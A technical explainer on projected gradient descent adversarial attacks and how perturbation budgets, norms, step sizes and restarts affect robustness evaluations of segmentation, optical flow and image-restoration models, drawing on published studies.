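# Projected gradient descent attacks and their limits for models that predict a value at every pixel

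## White-box attacks and models that predict every pixel

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to a neural network's input, called adversarial perturbations, that make the network's output wrong. Researchers mostly use PGD to test models whose weights they have, measuring how much accuracy remains under attack. They developed the method on image classifiers, which give one label per image. Many vision models instead predict a label or a number at every pixel, which is called dense prediction. These models can mark out the road ahead of a car, estimate how each part of a scene is moving, or sharpen a blurred photograph. PGD runs on them with almost no change to the code, but its results may not mean the same thing as they do for classifiers.

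### Gradients with respect to the input

Training a network adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output for image $x$ departs from the right answer $y$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives through a network, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe an attack as nearly the same procedure as training, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and optimises over the input.

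Backpropagation then gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry for every colour value in the image, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the loss. The simplest attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, uses these signs to choose a direction for each pixel, then shifts all the pixels at once.

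In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why shifts too small to notice can matter. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top \eta$. If no input value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Moving each one by one grey level out of 255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by about $590m$. With random signs the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is nearer $1.5m$ if the weights are of similar size.

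Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. The attack is exact on purely linear models. On one such model, which tells handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### White-box access

Computing $\nabla_x L$ requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, though PGD doesn't need that data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to submit inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justifies it as a way to test a system against the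 worst case.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) question the value of studying that worst case. They argue that someone who can read a model's weights and alter the pixels on their way into it might as well overwrite the prediction, and they would rather see work on physical attacks, such as stickers on stop signs. Their objection is fair when PGD is used to predict what criminals will do, but much weaker when it is used to measure robustness, since the tester normally has the weights anyway.

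An attacker does not always need the target's weights, because perturbations made on one network often fool another. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this to fool a phone's image-recognition app with printed pictures, without access to the app's model.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

In its usual form, the attacker's problem is

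$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ is the set of perturbations the tester allows. Most often $S$ contains every $\delta$ that changes no single input value by more than a budget $\varepsilon$.

When $y$ is the correct answer, raising the loss pushes the output away from it and any wrong answer will do. This is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the tester picks a wrong answer $y_{\text{target}}$ and lowers the loss measured against that. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give one-step versions of both, and apart from the label only a sign differs:

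$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\text{true}})\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Choosing a target class is useful when an untargeted attack could succeed by causing only a minor error. On ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand classes, an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, which produced errors such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

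A targeted attack on a dense model needs a target value for every pixel. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) show perturbed scenes for which an undefended model's output turns almost entirely to "grass" or "sky". In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) attack motion estimates with a target of zero everywhere, so a successful attack makes a moving scene look still. Targeted attacks are also practical because an untargeted attack normally needs the correct answer, which many dense benchmarks do not release for their test images.

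### From adversarial examples to PGD

Modern work on adversarial examples starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reversed the formula above by looking for the smallest perturbation that makes the network output a chosen label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, to label a string of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They also found that random noise was much less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while perturbations about one sixteenth as large, made for the specific model, left none. NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering gradient-based attacks in the same year, and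 dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004.

L-BFGS was slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient and requires a single pass of backpropagation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network. A perturbation of that size would be enormous for a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

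A one-step attack is only as good as the linear approximation it relies on. Kurakin and colleagues instead took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the image back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. In their second 2016 paper, they trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples, a form of defence called adversarial training. The model correctly classified 77.6% of clean images and 73.9% of images altered by the one-step attack used in training, which could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. The iterated version of the same attack cut accuracy to 1.5%, so testing with only one step would have made the model look robust.

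Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack on a single image. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which searches for weights that keep the average loss low even under attack. This formulation is appealing because it is not tied to a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small, every perturbation in $S$ leaves the loss small.

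Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network. PGD, which alternates gradient steps with a return to the allowed set, finds *some* high-loss perturbation, but a worse one may exist. To find out how much worse, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the networks they trained against PGD kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. All of this evidence came from classifiers that give each image one of ten labels, and from the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

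In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) call PGD the "de facto standard" for evaluating robustness. Both they and NIST cite Mądry and colleagues for the method, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues cite Kurakin. Mądry and colleagues themselves cite earlier work when they introduce the multi-step update. When the attack limits the change to each pixel value separately, Kurakin's clipping and Mądry's projection are the same operation, so either citation refers to the same basic algorithm. However, Kurakin's version starts at the clean image, while Mądry's experiments start at random points near it.

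### Dense prediction tasks

| Task | Input | Output at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | One image | One of $K$ classes, such as road or sky |
| Optical flow | Two consecutive video frames | A two-dimensional motion vector |
| Stereo disparity | Left and right views of one scene | A horizontal shift |
| Monocular depth | One image | A distance from the camera |
| Deblurring and denoising | A degraded image | Restored colour values |

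A segmentation model computes $K$ scores at each pixel, one for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. An optical flow model matches points across frames. If the point at (4, 5) in one frame appears at (7, 2) in the next, the flow there is (3, −3). A disparity model similarly matches points between images from two side-by-side cameras. Nearby objects shift more between the two views than distant ones, so the shift indicates distance. A monocular depth model has only one view, so it must infer distance from cues such as perspective and the familiar sizes of objects. Unlike these models, deblurring and denoising models output a picture.

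For attacks, the most important difference between the tasks is whether the model outputs labels or quantities. Segmentation is the only task in the table that gives labels. A label is right or wrong, so the tester can count how many pixels an attack flips from right to wrong. The other tasks are per-pixel regression, where the output is a continuous quantity. If the true motion is 3 pixels and the model predicts 3.1, the prediction has some error, but there is no natural threshold at which it becomes wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues note that regression has no absolute measure of correctness, so attack methods built around sorting pixels into right and wrong do not carry over directly. The tester has to decide what counts as damage by choosing an error metric and perhaps a tolerance.

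### What does raising the sum achieve?

A classifier's loss depends on a single decision. As an untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy, the probability of the correct class falls, and eventually the predicted label changes. The attack may keep raising the loss after that, but this doesn't matter because the classifier is already wrong.

A dense model has a decision or an estimate at every pixel, and the direct extension of PGD adds up the losses:

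$$\max_{\delta \in S} \sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x+\delta)_i,\, y_i\big),$$

where $f(x+\delta)_i$ is the prediction at pixel $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss there. Croce and colleagues put the number of predictions to flip in one image at 100,000 or more. A single perturbation has to flip them all, and PGD's only guide is the total.

The summed cross-entropy can rise without any more pixels being misclassified. Consider a two-class segmentation problem in which the model is already wrong at one pixel, where it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. Pushing that down to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the sum and changes no label. At another pixel, the model is right with probability 0.9. Pushing that down to 0.4 flips the label but adds only 0.8. An attack that maximises the sum can therefore gain more from the pixel that is already misclassified. Matyasko and colleagues report that, in practice, a small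 subset of misclassified pixels dominates the average. According to them, early segmentation studies that used plain PGD led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, which stronger attacks later overturned.

When a model predicts quantities, there are no flipped labels to count, but the total error is just as ambiguous. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) contrasts a classifier's finite set of classes with the field of vectors that a flow model predicts, which can be wrong in many ways. When Agnihotri and colleagues used PGD to pull a flow estimate toward zero, some parts reached the target while other predictions stayed intact. The average error from an untargeted attack is similarly ambiguous. If the attack raises the average length of the error vectors by one pixel, every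 vector might be off by one pixel more than before, which a driving system could perhaps tolerate, or one vector in a hundred might be off by a hundred pixels more, enough to misplace a pedestrian.

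## Choosing the perturbation budget

An attack result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what output they want, and how they may change the input. White-box access defines what they know, and the choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack defines their goal. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, together with a norm, limits how far they may move the input. These choices are usually enough for a classifier, but with a dense model the tester may also have to decide which images of a pair the attacker can change, whether one perturbation has to work on many scenes, and how to keep budgets comparable across image sizes.

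### Two norms and a valid range

Take colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\delta_j$ be the change to the $j$-th of the image's $d$ values. The two usual limits are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

The perturbed images that satisfy either limit form a ball around the clean image. The L∞ ball is a box, because each value is limited separately. The L2 ball is round, and all the values share its budget, so a large change in one place leaves less for everywhere else.

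An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets each red, green or blue value rise or fall by up to eight levels. A value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128.

The perturbed image must also be a valid image, so $x + \delta$ must stay between 0 and 1 whatever the budget. On the 8-bit scale of 0 to 255, a value of 250 can rise by only five levels, and a black pixel can't get any darker. In their CosPGD experiments, Agnihotri and colleagues first clip the perturbation to the ball, then clip the image to its valid range.

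A budget must also be expressed on the same scale as the network's inputs. For many networks, preprocessing subtracts a mean from the input and divides the result by a standard deviation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a robustness study of financial images, states its budgets on the raw 0-to-1 scale and converts them for such networks. With a standard deviation of 0.225, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.14. If the network expects inputs from −1 to 1, the same budget becomes 16/255, and a tester who forgets to convert it runs the attack at half the intended budget.

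Incorrect input scaling can make a network look much less robust than it is. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found that earlier experiments with adversarial patches had scaled the inputs of FlowNetC, an early flow network, differently from its training data. With the right scaling, the worst-case error under the largest patch fell from 197 pixels to 52.

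### Small does not mean invisible

Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed perturbations so that the perturbed image should look the same to a person. They treated the L∞ ball as a natural first choice and called for better ones. The ball captures perceptual similarity only roughly, because it sets the same limit for every pixel, even though noise of eight intensity levels is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel.

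*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures how visible an 8/255 attack is using LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look from a neural network's internal features. The perturbations averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. On a minority of images, the perturbation was visible on close inspection. The crop lies well outside the 8/255 ball despite scoring about the same as the attack, because it moves every sharp edge slightly and so changes some pixel values by far more than eight levels.

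### Converting between the norms

If all $d$ values change by exactly $\varepsilon_\infty$, the L2 norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon_\infty \sqrt{d}$, the largest possible in the L∞ ball. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2. A common L2 budget for classifiers is 128/255, or about 0.5, which is 24 times smaller. Spread evenly over the image, that budget changes each value by a third of one grey level.

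In *DRIFT* (2025), a defended classifier kept 68.3% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, 76.7% with an L2 budget of 0.5, and still 69.3% with an L2 budget of 3.0. These attacks did not take the defence into account, so the accuracies are probably too high, but their order is consistent with the arithmetic.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) sets $\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty$ to make comparisons between the norms fair. This gives both sets of perturbations the same maximum L2 norm, but the sets remain very different. An L2 budget of 12.2 covers everything in the 8/255 L∞ box, but it also lets the attacker turn a 7 by 7 patch from black to white. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3, which permits perturbations with an L2 norm of 8.4. Yet they found that L2 perturbations of only 4.5, enough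 to invert 20 pixels, could be large enough to confuse a person. No conversion between budgets makes the two norms equivalent, and we can infer little about robustness under one norm from results under the other.

### The effect of resolution

| Image size | Colour values | L2 norm of an 8/255 change everywhere | L2 budget of 128/255 spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 2.3 grey levels |
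| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33 grey levels |
| 1024 × 436 | 1,339,392 | 36.3 | 0.11 grey levels |

The smallest image size in the table comes from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the largest comes from Sintel, an optical flow benchmark made from an animated film. When a fixed L2 budget is spread evenly over an image, each value can change less as the image grows. At Sintel's size, each value can change by only a third as much as at 224 by 224, so a dense model tested on larger images can look more robust for that reason alone.

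An L∞ budget lets each input value change by up to the same amount, whatever the image size. This suits dense models better than classifiers in one respect. A larger image gives an attacker more values to use in changing a classifier's single decision, but a dense model's number of predictions grows with the number of inputs.

Optical flow researchers who prefer L2 can divide the image size out. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, which introduces an attack called PCFA, uses the limit

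$$\|(\delta_t, \delta_{t+1})\|_2 \le \varepsilon_2 \sqrt{2IC},$$

where $\delta_t$ and $\delta_{t+1}$ are the perturbations of the two frames, $I$ is the number of pixels in a frame and $C$ the number of colour channels. This makes $\varepsilon_2$ the root-mean-square change per colour value. A setting of 0.01 means a typical change of 1% of the colour range, or about 2.5 grey levels. Most of the PCFA experiments use 0.005. For a pair of Sintel frames, that allows a total L2 norm of 8.2, sixteen times the classifier budget of 0.5. A reader who saw only "L2, ε = 0.005" would guess that the attack was far weaker than it was.

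Resizing complicates even an L∞ comparison. To save computation, Schrodi and colleagues shrank frames from KITTI, a driving benchmark, to 256 by 640 for their image-wide attacks. An attacker who perturbs the image after resizing controls exactly what the network receives, but one who perturbs the original file may lose part of a fine pattern when resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Testers should therefore state the image size and the pipeline stage at which the budget applies.

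### Pairs of images and shared perturbations

Flow and stereo models take two images, so the attacker can change one, change both independently, or add the same pattern to both. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) perturbs only the first frame of a flow pair, whereas PCFA can perturb both. Under L∞, adding the second frame doubles the number of values the attacker controls without changing $\varepsilon$, so the same "8/255" can describe two different threat models. Under L2, the tester must also say whether the budget applies to each frame or to the pair. PCFA's limit applies to the pair, so the attacker can put most of the perturbation in one frame.

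Whether the two frames share a perturbation affects the results. The PCFA experiments attacked RAFT, a widely used flow network, on KITTI with $\varepsilon_2 = 0.005$ and a target of zero motion. Separate perturbations for the two frames reduced the average predicted motion to 3.8 pixels, while one pattern added to both reduced it to 5.4. The average was 32.4 pixels in a run where the optimisation failed and left the perturbation at its starting values. Separate perturbations were stronger on four of the five networks tested; PWC-Net was the exception.

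All of these attacks tailor the perturbation to the specific input images. A universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to every input, is much weaker. Under universal perturbations with the same budget, RAFT still predicted an average motion of more than 28 pixels.

Schrodi and colleagues also found that small universal perturbations did little harm, and concluded that flow networks are robust as long as attackers cannot access the image stream. That conclusion is too strong, because their test used only a five-step attack. A universal PCFA perturbation made on KITTI's training frames shifted RAFT's predictions on the test frames by 3.5 pixels on average, which is far from erasing the motion but not negligible.

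### Does the correct output change?

When we measure an attack's success against a reference $y$, we assume that $y$ is still correct for the perturbed image. This is a safe assumption in segmentation with a small budget, because faint speckle on a road doesn't change the correct label for its pixels.

With a large enough budget, an attacker can erase the information that any task depends on. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into uniform grey. They were criticising an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attack. Schrodi and colleagues tested universal perturbations at budgets up to 0.5. At 0.5, two uniformly grey frames are already possible, and no network could recover motion from them.

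For dense models, a budget too small to erase the content of a whole image can still erase the detail in some regions. At 8/255, the attacker can flatten any patch whose pixel values lie within 16 levels of each other, such as a dim stretch of tarmac or an overcast sky. An optical flow model then has no texture to match in that patch, so its error there is hardly the model's fault.

Optical flow poses a further difficulty because it describes *apparent* motion. A pattern added at the same place in both frames stands still, like dirt on a lens. The PCFA paper argues that perturbed frames have a different, unknown ground truth, so it measures robustness as the change from the model's prediction on the unattacked frames. *Test-Time Defense* keeps the original ground truth, which seems more relevant for a driving system because the attack doesn't change how the other cars move.

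In image restoration, the correct output can contain the perturbation. Suppose a denoiser receives $x + n$, a clean image plus noise, and the attacker adds $\delta$. If $\delta$ is more noise, the correct output is still $x$. But the same input could be a noisy photograph of a scene with a faint texture $\delta$ that a good denoiser should keep, which would make the correct output $x + \delta$. A model that passed $\delta$ through would therefore have an error of up to 8/255 at every value, measured against $x$, without having malfunctioned.

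The budget is even harder to judge for deblurring. Blur suppresses fine detail, so undoing it requires amplifying fine detail, and even a perfect inverse of the blur would amplify a fine pattern in $\delta$. Agnihotri and colleagues attack deblurring with the same budget of about 8/255 that they use for segmentation and flow, but that budget isn't equivalent across the three tasks. Testers can estimate how much of the damage is specific to the attack by comparing it with the damage from random noise of the same norm.

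### Reporting a curve

Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, and a model's ranking or apparent safety may depend on it. When Mądry and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3, its accuracy stayed high up to that value and dropped sharply just beyond it. A score at 0.3 alone would not have shown the drop. Plotting the score over several budgets shows where a model fails and lets readers with a different threat model find the budget they care about.

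| Evaluation | Task | Norm | Budgets, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues, 2021 | Optical flow | L∞ | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| PCFA, 2022 | Optical flow | L2, root mean square | 0.13 to 12.8 |
| CosPGD, 2023 | Segmentation, flow, deblurring | L∞ | About 8 |
| DispBench, 2025 | Stereo disparity | L∞ | 8 |
| Matyasko and colleagues, 2026 | Segmentation | L∞ | 0.25, 0.5, 1; or 4, 8, 12 |

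The 2025 entry is a stereo benchmark by Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues. Its example attacks use 8/255, and it also offers an L2 option. The 8/255 budget comes from classification. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still describes it as common there, though that paper uses 4/255 for its own medical images. Using 8/255 makes results easy to compare with older ones, but nothing about stereo or optical flow favors it over other budgets.

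Matyasko and colleagues choose the range of budgets to suit the model. They use 4, 8 and 12 grey levels only for segmentation models trained with a strong recent form of adversarial training. They test undefended models and those with an older defence at 1 grey level (1/255) or less, because an undefended model can lose nearly all its accuracy at 1 level and testing larger budgets would add no information. Their smallest budget, a quarter of a grey level, is possible only because the network takes floating-point numbers as input. Saving the perturbed picture as an 8-bit image would round every value back to the original, so a weakness at that budget matters only if the attacker can change the data after the file has been decoded.

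## Running projected gradient descent step by step

With the norm and budget fixed, PGD searches the allowed perturbations for one that maximises the attack loss. It starts at a random point, takes steps along the gradient to increase the loss, and projects back onto the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The method is called "descent" because optimisation usually minimises a function. An untargeted attack maximises the loss by minimising its negative.

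### The algorithm

The tester supplies an input $x$, a reference output $y$, a budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of iterations $T$.

1. Draw a random perturbation $\delta$ from the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and clip $x+\delta$ to the valid range from 0 to 1.
2. Run the model on $x+\delta$ and compute the attack loss.
3. Backpropagate to the input to get the gradient $g$.
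4. Move $\delta$ by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In a targeted attack, go the opposite way.
5. If $\delta$ has left the ball, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside.
6. Clip $x+\delta$ to the valid range again.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until $T$ iterations are done, then compute the loss once more and return the best perturbation found along the way.

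Under an L∞ budget, steps 4 and 5 become

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

Every input value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$, and the clipping cuts off anything beyond the budget. Under an L2 budget, they become

$$u = \delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow u \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2}\Big).$$

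Here the whole step has length $\alpha$, and each value changes in proportion to its gradient. If the perturbation's norm then exceeds the budget, the projection shrinks every entry by the same factor. With a budget of 0.5, it multiplies a perturbation with a norm of 0.8 by 0.625, which keeps the direction the same. A tester who attacks several images at once has to compute the gradient and perturbation norms separately for each image, or the images will share one budget.

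Clipping to the valid range can't push the perturbation out of the ball, because it only moves a value closer to the clean one.

Neither update depends on the overall scale of the gradient, so summing a dense model's attack loss over pixels gives the same step as averaging it, even though averaging over 100,000 pixels makes every gradient entry 100,000 times smaller. The relative weights of the pixels in the loss still matter because they change the gradient's direction.

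Step 7 keeps the best perturbation because the loss can fall from one iteration to the next, for example when a fixed step overshoots a peak. When attacking a classifier, the tester can stop as soon as the label is wrong, but an attack on a dense model has no single point at which it succeeds. The tester must decide whether "best" means the highest attack loss or the most damage, which may occur at different iterations.

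Mucsányi and colleagues suggest stopping when the image barely changes between iterations, for example when the L2 norm of the change is below 0.00001. This rarely happens with the sign update, because even a single value that keeps jumping back and forth across its best setting changes by $\alpha$ each time, which is far above that threshold. Testers usually fix the number of iterations in advance. "PGD-20" means PGD with 20 iterations.

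### One pixel through six steps

Suppose a single colour value is 0.500, the L∞ budget is 8/255 (0.0314) and the step size is 0.01. The random start offsets the value by −0.020, and its gradient is positive at every iteration.

| Iteration | Offset after the step | Offset after projection | Colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −0.020 | 0.480 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
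| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.530 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0314 | 0.5314 |

The first two steps cancel the random start, and the value reaches the edge of the budget on the sixth. It then stays there as long as the gradient is positive. If the gradient turned negative, the next step would reduce the offset to 0.0214, because PGD discards the part of each step that goes past the edge.

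An attack that starts from the clean image gets only to 0.030 after three steps, so it needs a fourth to reach the edge of the ball at 0.0314. An attack that starts from the opposite edge, at −0.0314, would need seven steps.

The shortfall after three steps is only about a third of a grey level, which hardly matters. The bigger problem is that a value can't change direction and still get near the edge of the budget in three steps. If its gradient flips once, two steps one way and one step back leave it only 0.010 from where it began, or a third of the budget. A random start also leaves many values short of the edge. If the starting offsets are spread evenly over the budget and every gradient keeps its sign, only 48% of the values reach the edge within three steps, and the average value ends 73% of the way from the clean image to the edge. With a step size of 2/255, another common choice,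 even an attack from the clean image gets only to 6/255 in three steps.

A model that looks robust after three steps may therefore have been tested with a smaller budget than the one reported. Such results show how quickly an attack makes progress, but they shouldn't be quoted as robustness at 8/255.

Larger steps reduce the problem without removing it. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255. They first searched for the best step size, from a fifth of the budget to twice the budget. After three steps, 74.5% of the input values were at the edge and the classifier's accuracy was 46.74%. After seven, 86.9% were at the edge and accuracy had fallen to 43.19%.

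### What the sign discards

The L∞ and L2 updates both choose the step $s$ with the largest estimated increase in loss, subject to a limit on the step's size. For a small step, the loss changes by about $g^\top s$. If no entry of $s$ may exceed $\alpha$ in absolute value, the best step is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the L2 norm of $s$ may not exceed $\alpha$, the best step points along the gradient $g$.

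Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so an input value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This doesn't weaken the attack under an L∞ limit as long as the linear approximation holds, because the limit applies to each value separately. It would weaken the attack under an L2 limit, which applies to all the changes combined, because moving values that barely matter leaves less room to move the others.

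The angle between the sign step and the gradient is smaller when the gradient's entries are closer in magnitude. If the entries follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the angle is about 37 degrees. If a hundredth of the entries are equally large and the rest are close to zero, it is about 84 degrees, and most of the step changes input values that barely affect the loss.

The sign also makes the step size easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues used it. A step size of 0.01 means the same thing for any model, whereas the size of a step along the raw gradient depends on the gradient's scale. Input gradients are usually tiny, so Yang and colleagues had to try raw-gradient step sizes from 1 into the tens of thousands.

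Their experiments also test whether keeping the sizes of the gradient's components, which the sign update discards, strengthens the attack. The table compares the sign update with two versions that use the raw gradient, all against the same CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Values at the edge after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
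| Raw gradient | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient with an unclipped running total | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The raw-gradient attack begins well and then falls behind. Yang and colleagues attribute its falling behind to the projection. When a large gradient pushes a value past the limit, clipping cuts it back and discards the information about how strongly the loss favoured that direction. Part of the attack's early lead may come from its starting point, because they gave each method the start that suited it best, which was random for the sign update and the clean image for the other two.

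Their fix is to keep a second copy of the perturbation that is never clipped. The attack adds each raw gradient to this copy and clips only the version it feeds to the network. In the one-pixel example, an unclipped value well past 0.0314 would need several negative gradients to move back inside the limit.

This version did at least as well as the sign update on every network they tested, but never beat it by more than 1.2 percentage points in seven steps. So the sign isn't necessary, but a tester loses little by using it. Mucsányi and colleagues also treat using the sign as a choice people make on empirical grounds.

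The reason the sign works so well is less clear. Yang and colleagues credit its ability to push many values to the edge. They support this with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, which puts an upper limit on how much the loss can rise in one step. The limit grows with the distance the perturbation moves, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger rise. Their own method is also a partial counterexample, since it does more damage than the sign update with fewer values at the edge.

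### Step size, iterations and restarts

If the step size is too small, the attack runs out of iterations before it has used the full perturbation budget. If the step size is too large, the attack can't settle on values between the edges of the allowed range. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ or more, every step under L∞ moves each value with a nonzero gradient to one edge or the other, so the attack tries only corners of the box.

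As a quick check, multiplying the step size by the number of steps and dividing by the budget gives the furthest a value can travel, measured in budgets. Crossing the whole ball takes 2 budgets. The table applies this check to several published settings. The 2017 settings are Mądry's, and the 2024 setting is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. The last two are from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence, and *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool.

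| Setting | Budget | Step size | Steps | Furthest travel, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, evaluation, 2017 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, training, 2017 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, evaluation, 2017 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, training, 2024 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, evaluation, 2026 | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | 20 or 100 | 2 or 10 |
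| Automated testing tool, default, 2026 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 100 | 25 |

The 40-step digit attack falls short of 2, but this matters less because most pixels in those images are pure black or white. Those pixels can move in only one direction, so their allowed range is half as wide.

Attacks used during training take few steps because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a 10-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as a normal one. An evaluation has to run only once, so it can use more steps.

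If there is enough compute, PGD can also use restarts, which repeat the whole attack from new random points. An image then counts as robust only if every run fails. Restarts need random starting points because PGD would otherwise follow the same path each time.

On handwritten digits, a single run of 40 steps left Mądry's adversarially trained classifier with 93.2% accuracy. A single run of 100 steps lowered accuracy to 91.8%, 20 runs of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, and 20 runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. The last attack needed 50 times as many gradient computations as the first, and it raised the measured error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%.

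### Does PGD find the worst perturbation?

The loss inside the ball can have many local maxima, and an attack that only moves uphill may stop at a low one. Mądry's 100,000 restarts per image tested how much this matters in practice.

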